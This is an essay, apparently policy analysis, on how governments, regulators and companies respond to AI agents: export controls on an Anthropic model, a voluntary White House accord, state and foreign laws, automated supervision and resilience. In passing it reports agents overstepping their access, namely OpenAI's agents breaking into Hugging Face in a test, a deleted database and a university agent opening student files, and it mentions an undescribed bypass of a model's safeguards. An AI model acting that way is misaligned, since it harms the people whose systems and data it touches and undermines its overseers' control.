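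The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers, which Anthropic itself has complained about. However, the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

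Even on his theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing, and the two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method of bypassing them was enough to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find. The government published no findings, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. That made the order look like retaliation to some observers.

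The order also hurt defenders because security teams lost the models along with everyone else, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and told the court that losing access was undermining its business.

The department backed down in two steps. About two weeks after the first letter, it let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of organisations use Mythos again, as Tech Policy Press reported. It then lifted the controls entirely. Rasser dates Fable's return to June 30, after an 18-day shutdown, while Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that access began to return on July 1. The legal question was still open in late July.

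A state can therefore act within a day when one official claims the power and one company controls the product. This is weak evidence against the second premise, that institutions adapt slowly for lasting reasons. A court might strike down another such order, and the government has few people who could check whether it was needed. According to Rasser, the government's AI testing centre has about 30 staff and spends roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart. The order also covered only foreigners' access to a finished product. Nine days after Fable returned, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a similar order would not have prevented the break-in.

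Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with a range of milder remedies. If someone found a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the agency might require a patch and monitoring. For an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing temporary limits, and 30 days to publish a written finding. Orders would lapse if the agency missed the deadlines. The June shutdown was shorter than 30 days, so his plan would mainly make orders more precise and let companies contest mistakes.

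### What the September accord requires

On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some companies already did these things in some form.

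The accord set no deadlines, but 65 days later, on December 3, the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, they are to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is roughly what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

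The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". As Stan notes, it sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 and never receive a report. Each company writes its own minimum standards and pays its own auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the weak law of 1838. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, nor has any foreign developer.

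The promises could still have some indirect legal effect. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it may be deceiving its customers, which consumer-protection law prohibits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already rests partly on the claim that the company misled the public about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he will know which companies have missed their deadlines.

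Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals do have a motive to expose each other's failures, but also to exaggerate them. The accord's best feature may be a sentence that allows its steps to become law later. If the auditors produce useful reports, Congress will have a tested model to copy.

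### Why Congress has not passed a national law

By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two days later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law.

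Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

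Other proposals that have not become law include the FRONTIER Act, a Senate draft based on a duty of care, and a bill for an AI Safety Board, which opponents blocked. A duty of care would leave courts or regulators to decide which precautions are reasonable for an agent.

Preemption is the hardest issue to settle because each side fears a bad trade. Companies want one national rule, since they release the same model in every state. States don't want to give up existing laws in exchange for federal duties that may turn out to be weak. Suppose Congress overrode state laws for three years, effective immediately, but the new auditors needed 18 months to start work. Developers would face fewer duties than before for half of that period. Agents might also change enormously over the three years.

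The disagreement over state AI laws doesn't follow party lines. In 2025, Republican leaders put a provision in a budget bill to discourage such laws for the next ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, using the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

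Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can also veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

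### State, European and Asian laws

Other governments have passed binding rules, at very different speeds.

| Rule | Proposed | Takes effect | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | Providers of public services answer for what their models produce |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
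| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Added during negotiations | August 2025 | Developers document their models, and those with the most capable ones also manage serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, logs and human oversight |

California passed SB 53 quickly partly because an earlier attempt had failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53 dropped the parts that had drawn the most opposition, such as liability for developers that failed to prevent a catastrophe. That made it easier to pass, but its definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Colorado attempted more in 2024 with a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, then postponed its effective date from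 February to June 2026.

The European Union is phasing in the AI Act. Its bans on a few practices, such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm, have applied since February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models followed that August, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Lawmakers postponed the next set of duties, for high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, and industry had lobbied for a delay. The main duties for listed uses will now start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

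China took only four months to bring a rule on chatbots from public draft into force. An agency wrote it, so it needed no legislative vote, and companies had little prospect of overturning it in court. Industry and experts still won changes. The draft required providers to ensure that training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for text from the open internet. The final version required effective steps to improve the data. The rule covered what chatbots write, so it did not settle what an agent may buy, delete or sign.

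Singapore addressed agents more directly in January 2026, when it published a governance framework specifically for them. It advises companies to limit each agent's access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve an action, and test and monitor agents after they start work. These are sensible answers to cases like the deleted database at PocketOS. Singapore could publish the framework so early and can revise it easily largely because it is voluntary, but that also means a careless company can ignore it.

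### What countries have agreed together

The United Nations has produced wide agreement on AI but few obligations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. It calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding. Neither are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019.

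UN members also agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. They settled the terms in August 2025, and the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members over American opposition in February 2026, 17 months after the first agreement. The panel summarises evidence but may not recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. The dialogue is a yearly meeting with no power to make rules.

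The panel could still help governments interpret evidence faster, especially those that can't afford their own testing centres. It can't force a company to hand over records or a country to stop an agent.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a legally binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they don't have to apply the treaty to national security. These exceptions made the treaty easier to sign, but they exclude much of what agents do.

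International agreements bind little because countries can refuse to join, so negotiators weaken the text until the important countries accept it. This also happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues. A channel is easier to accept than a limit because neither country has to give up a capability. A few days later, Trump asked why he would want to cooperate further when America was leading.

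### Slow procedure or political disagreement

Two common explanations for this delay are that lawmaking is slow by nature and that politicians disagree. If procedure is the main obstacle, even popular measures should take years. If disagreement is the main obstacle, popular measures should pass quickly while contested ones stall under the same rules.

Disagreement seems to slow the US Congress more than procedure does. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, 11 months after senators first introduced it. Since then the same Congress, with the same committees and presidential veto, has failed to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws.

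Treaties can be quick too. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union told other countries only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it took effect a month after that. Negotiators started from voluntary guidelines that international officials had already written, and hardly any government wanted to defend secrecy after Chernobyl.

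However, these quick laws were narrow. The Take It Down Act deals with a harm that almost everyone recognises and condemns. The Chernobyl convention required warnings but did not make reactors safer, and a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants was not adopted until 1994 and did not enter into force until 1996. A duty to report incidents involving agents would probably be narrow enough to adopt quickly, but detailed rules on what agents may do would not.

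The EU is the best evidence that procedure, as well as disagreement, delays regulation. Its institutions settled most of their disagreements over the AI Act in a political deal in December 2023, but the first duties for high-risk AI systems will start four years later. Technical standards took longer to write than lawmakers had allowed for. Companies kept lobbying, but disagreement can't explain all of the delay. The institutions approved the postponement of these duties in less than a year, which suggests that they can remove a duty faster than they can prepare one.

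The two causes, procedure and disagreement, also reinforce each other. A procedure with many vetoes does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, but it lets a small group block a contested bill. China's quick rule is consistent with this, since its agency faced fewer vetoes. Disagreement doesn't refute the second premise, because disputes over preemption or competition with China could last as long as any procedure. But such disputes can also end suddenly after a disaster, which procedural delays rarely do.

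In 2027, the new Congress could provide a cleaner test by separating a narrow measure, such as compulsory incident reporting, from the fight over state law. If the measure passed within months, that would be good evidence that disagreement had been the main obstacle. If large majorities in both parties supported it and companies still had no duty to report two years later, procedure would be the better explanation.

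## Faster oversight, slower deployment or greater resilience

The fourth premise of the pessimistic case, that nothing else closes the gap in time, could fail even if Congress never passes an AI law. Institutions can react faster, people can introduce agents more slowly, or society can make each mistake less costly. A rough formula shows how each of these reduces harm:

harm = actions per day × share that go wrong × days until someone stops them × damage per mistake

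Faster oversight reduces the number of days, slower deployment reduces the number of actions, and resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, reduces the damage. Because these three terms multiply, modest improvements in all of them could produce a large improvement overall.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can save time by writing a rule before anyone needs it. One such rule, a capability trigger, imposes certain duties once a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a company's network unaided. The European Union's AI Act has a cruder trigger based on computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Computing power is easy to measure, but it has become a less reliable guide to what a model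 can do.

Measuring ability directly is harder. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set the trigger at 16 hours, the developer and the regulator could both have cited that result in court to support their case. One solution is to apply the duties unless the developer can show that its model falls short of the trigger. Anthropic did this under its own policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons such as biological ones. A policy like this needs no legislation, but the company can rewrite it.

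Expiry dates address the opposite problem, rules that outlast their usefulness. A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to show that it still works. But a useful law can also lapse through neglect. A 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025. It had wide support in both parties, yet Congress took about six weeks to revive it, and did so only temporarily. Expiry dates are therefore better for detailed technical requirements than for basic protections.

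### Trials under supervision

Regulators can also learn about a product before it spreads. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a "sandbox" in 2016, where firms try new products on a small scale under its supervision. It has since added AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* explains that the FCA works with each firm and a technical partner, Advai, and will use what it learns in its wider policy. The FCA (2026) has announced a second group of firms and reports that applications to its sandbox and a related service rose 49% in a year.

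The best-measured benefit of the sandbox is to the firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it than firms that had not yet entered. That doesn't show whether their customers were any safer. Firms that volunteer for supervision are also probably more careful than those that don't.

Trials can speed up the deployment that regulators are trying to keep pace with. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), British banks lead their European rivals in trying agents on customer-facing tasks, partly because of the FCA's approach. Such trials still seem worthwhile if they are small and easy to stop, since the FCA would otherwise discover the same faults after a full launch.

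### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting private companies do much of the regulating. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised payments by agents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
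3. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay engineers more than a government can. The law would specify only the outcome, so the legislature would not need to understand each new technique.

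The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many of the top-rated bonds failed. The US government had recognised those agencies, so a public licence is not enough. Hadfield and Clark's answer is the fourth step, under which a regulator whose clients did badly would lose its licence.

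That answer works for frequent harms but not for rare ones. If an agent completes *n* jobs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A private regulator would therefore need about three million jobs without a disaster to show that the rate is below one in a million. A payment company could collect that much evidence in a day, but nobody could collect it for agents that run power stations. The auditors in September's White House accord differ from the private regulators in the proposal because, although the companies choose them, no government licenses them or judges their results.

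### Regulators that use agents

The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms. It will take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, such as law and accountancy firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that the transition should run from late 2028 through 2030, although PYMNTS calls the increase overnight.

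"Legislation will never keep up," the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June. Rathi (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that buy-now-pay-later loans took about six years to come under the FCA's formal authority, though the FCA intervened before then. It is now exploring using agents as a "first responder" to market abuse. They would search a billion rows of data a day. A person reading one row a second would need almost 32 years to read that much.

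*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of the future of retail finance for the FCA, has the most detailed plan. It recommends an "agentic supervisory model" in which agents sort firms' submissions, test the evidence, draft requests for more and compare firms with one another. If an update makes a widely used model slightly worse at handling complaints, each bank may notice too little to act on, while a regulator watching 50 banks could see the pattern. This is the best reason to automate supervision, because hiring more people to inspect one firm at a time would not reveal it.

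Mills told the Financial Times that regulators were in "an arms race", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. Even so, his plan would only let agents recommend actions or prepare them for a person to approve. They could not act by themselves while people just watched the results.

The FCA has moved some way towards this. It is building a tool to speed up the authorisation of new firms, with people still making the decisions. In October it announced plans to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. But a speech Rathi drafted that month gave no timetable for the agents that would review cases, EconoTimes reports.

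Other regulators have adopted AI quickly, mostly for simpler work. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of 35 supervisory authorities used AI, up from 24% a year earlier. According to its *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), the most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, though about 46% used it to analyse data. Financial authorities in emerging and developing economies are less likely to use AI tools for supervision (53%, compared with 85% in advanced economies), according to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*.

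Adoption figures don't show whether the tools catch anything. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. That figure is the department's own, and the software flagged suspicious cheques but didn't pursue cases as an agent would. Evidence that agents help regulators stop harm sooner is still scarce.

### Who checks an automated regulator

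Governments have already automated enforcement badly. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often with no human review. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated decisions and found 93% of them wrong. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that each new layer of algorithmic control leaves people less room to make decisions. They want people to lead audits, and they want a record of the goals people give agents so that responsibility can be traced. Mills's rule that a person must approve each action partly meets this objection, but approval can become a formality.

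Suppose an agent screens 100,000 firms, about as many as the FCA will supervise, and 1,000 of them have a serious problem. The agent catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 firms with a problem and 4,950 without one, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If checking each flagged firm takes two hours, the work would occupy about seven people for a year. That is affordable, but a manager who wants faster results could cut the two hours to five minutes, which would make human approval a very weak check on the agent's errors.

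People who did not build the agent should check it. They could plant known violations in the data and count how many the agent finds. They should also inspect a random sample of the firms it cleared, since otherwise no one would discover the violations it missed. Running the regulator's agent and the banks' agents on different models would help, because two copies of one model may overlook the same mistake.

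Decisions can still be explained if the agent's suspicion only starts a case. A trader accused of market abuse doesn't need to know how the agent picked her out if the FCA has to prove its case from the trades themselves. Firms and individuals can already take the FCA's enforcement decisions to an independent tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh. Appeals protect people less when the FCA takes no formal action. For example, customers of a dishonest firm that the agent ranked as low-risk have no formal decision to appeal, and may never learn of the ranking.

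### Slower release and narrower permissions

A developer can slow deployment by releasing a model in stages, first to people who will use it for defence, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the release led the FCA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury to urgently contact the largest financial firms about cyber risks.

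Staged release delays wider access only briefly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the leading models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run. But to make the delay last, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and then ordinary access to the leading companies' models. Each new technology could bring demands for similar restrictions.

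Their best historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later removed most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the limits had lasted, much of that benefit might have come later or elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects its users, while a capable agent can also attack other people.

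Limits on permissions are a more selective way to slow down. On July 3, Singapore's central bank published a white paper on safeguards, known as SAFR, that apply while financial agents run, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority's inquiry into industry safeguards for autonomous AI agents* (2026). The trade publication A-Team Insight explains that the safeguards treat each action separately, so permission can depend on circumstances and timing. For instance, an agent might be allowed to pay a regular supplier at noon but need a person's approval to send the same sum to a new account at 3 a.m.

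A bank or hospital can set such limits without waiting for its rivals or another country to act, which makes them the most practical way to slow deployment in critical sectors. However, these limits do not restrict agents that belong to criminals.

### The slowdown debate and its lawsuits

A coordinated slowdown would go much further by delaying the development of stronger models. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started his own AI company that year.

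By September 2026, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all backed calls to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that their motives may be selfish, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. A slowdown could protect the companies already in front and spare them some enormous computing bills. Those benefits are a reason to examine the terms of any agreement closely, but they aren't evidence that the danger isn't real.

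The executives disagreed about how to coordinate. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

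American antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and similar speeches by several executives usually aren't enough. An actual agreement to slow down would be riskier. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that such a safety argument could not justify suppressing competition. However, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. The safest legal way to coordinate a slowdown is therefore to ask Congress to require it, but this would face the same legislative delays that the slowdown was meant to offset.

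Official guidance could help with the narrower problem of sharing safety information. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In Britain, Rathi has promised that the FCA, which enforces competition law in finance, will be "pragmatic" when banks need to share intelligence to defend the whole system.

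On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued for the opposite result, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four of the companies now face both this suit and claims that they agreed to slow down. Even if the nonprofits won, the order would bind only five companies, and a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced.

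A pause would give institutions a useful but limited amount of time. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month pause would prevent roughly a 3.2-fold increase. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated the convention on warnings in five months, but the AI Act took about 40 months to become law. The leading developers would also lose most of their advantage if developers elsewhere kept working during the pause, since open-weight models were about seven months behind on one of the AI Security Institute's tests. The United States is unlikely to accept a pause without a similar promise from China and some way to check it.

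People would also wait longer for any benefits from the delayed models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) agrees that slowing down can provide valuable time, but objects to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A short pause to repair a particular fault, such as OpenAI's in July, is much easier to justify than an open-ended one because it has a clear end and the company can show what it used the time for.

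### What resilience can absorb

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It has the advantage of working whatever caused the harm. For example, a hospital with a good backup can restore its records whether an intruder, a faulty agent or a burst pipe destroyed them.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers safer and improved patch distribution, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and it became mainly a tool for defenders. They admit these changes were painful. The backlog of flaws Claude found suggests the present change may be harder.

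Hospitals show the value and limits of a manual fallback. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the data of Ireland's public health service, which shut down its network and went back to pen and paper. This kept hospitals open, but many patients waited longer for care. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, yet the service needed about four months to restore all its servers.

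Such attacks may also kill patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals. About three in 100 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, normally die during a hospital stay, compared with about four in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began. The paper estimates that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

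Backups cannot undo a death, the copying of a medical record or an accidental war. For such harms, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend barriers at the points where an attacker would have to act in the physical world. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need materials and equipment to make it, so companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders. This is sensible, but it prevents harm, so its success would be little evidence of how well society could recover from an attack.

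Resilience also depends on learning from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar system for agents could have recorded the incident in which a university agent opened students' files it didn't need. Companies may resist reporting if the reports could help someone sue them, so lawmakers would probably have to offer some protection.

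Insurance can pay for losses that money can repair, and insurers can require precautions before they offer cover. But insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies, and they struggle to cover faults that affect thousands of customers at once. Governments could cover part of such losses, but their own capacity has been weak too. For example, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

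Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this neglect to the number of bodies that have to cooperate. Legislatures must provide money, agencies must share warnings, and schools, hospitals and power companies must act on them. One official can restrict an AI company much more quickly. A hospital can buy its own backups without asking anyone, but resilience that needs public money is subject to the slowness described in the second premise.

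### One hospital, with all three

Suppose a hospital lets an agent handle 1,000 medication orders a day. After a faulty update, one order in 1,000 would cause lasting harm, and staff take 30 days to notice. The hospital could reduce the toll in several ways:

| What the hospital does | Patients with lasting harm |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 |
| Checks results automatically and finds the fault in 7 days | 7 |
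| Limits the agent to one-fifth of the orders | 6 |
| Trains and equips staff to prevent lasting harm in 80% of cases | 6 |
| All three | About 0.3 |

Each measure alone reduces the harm by a factor of four or five, but together they reduce it by a factor of more than 100. This calculation assumes the measures work independently, which is somewhat optimistic. Nurses who see the agent get thousands of orders right may watch their patients less closely, and checking software built on the same model may miss the same errors.

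A local trial would combine faster oversight with slower deployment. The hospital could let the agent draft orders for a month while staff wrote the real ones, then compare the two. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a good reason to run such a trial. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

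An automatic shut-off conflicts with cutting staff. If the checking software stops the agent at 2 a.m., someone has to be able to process the orders by hand. A hospital that dismissed its pharmacists to pay for the agent might be safer leaving it on when it is slightly faulty. The shut-off is useful only if the hospital keeps a fallback. Introducing the agent slowly helps by giving staff regular practice at the work.

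Slower deployment also conflicts with defence, because intruders won't wait for the hospital to finish a year-long review of all its software. The hospital should be slow to give agents authority over patients but quicker to use them to search for security flaws, starting on a copy of its systems where a mistake can't hurt anyone. A strict rule that delayed both uses equally would leave the hospital more exposed to attack.

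The conflict over cost is the hardest to resolve. Suppose an agent saves a hospital $1 million a year, and keeping enough trained staff to work without it costs $300,000. The hospital still saves $700,000, but a rival that skips the fallback saves the full $1 million and will look better run until something goes wrong. An insurer or regulator could remove that advantage by requiring every hospital to switch its agents off for one shift a year and report how it coped. People could support this drill without agreeing on how capable AI will become, and existing hospital inspectors could probably supervise it.

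The fourth premise is therefore too strong for the agents that a well-funded hospital deploys, because the hospital can limit them, check them and keep working without them. It is much closer to the truth for a small clinic that can't afford spare staff, and for intruders' agents, whose permissions hospitals can't set.
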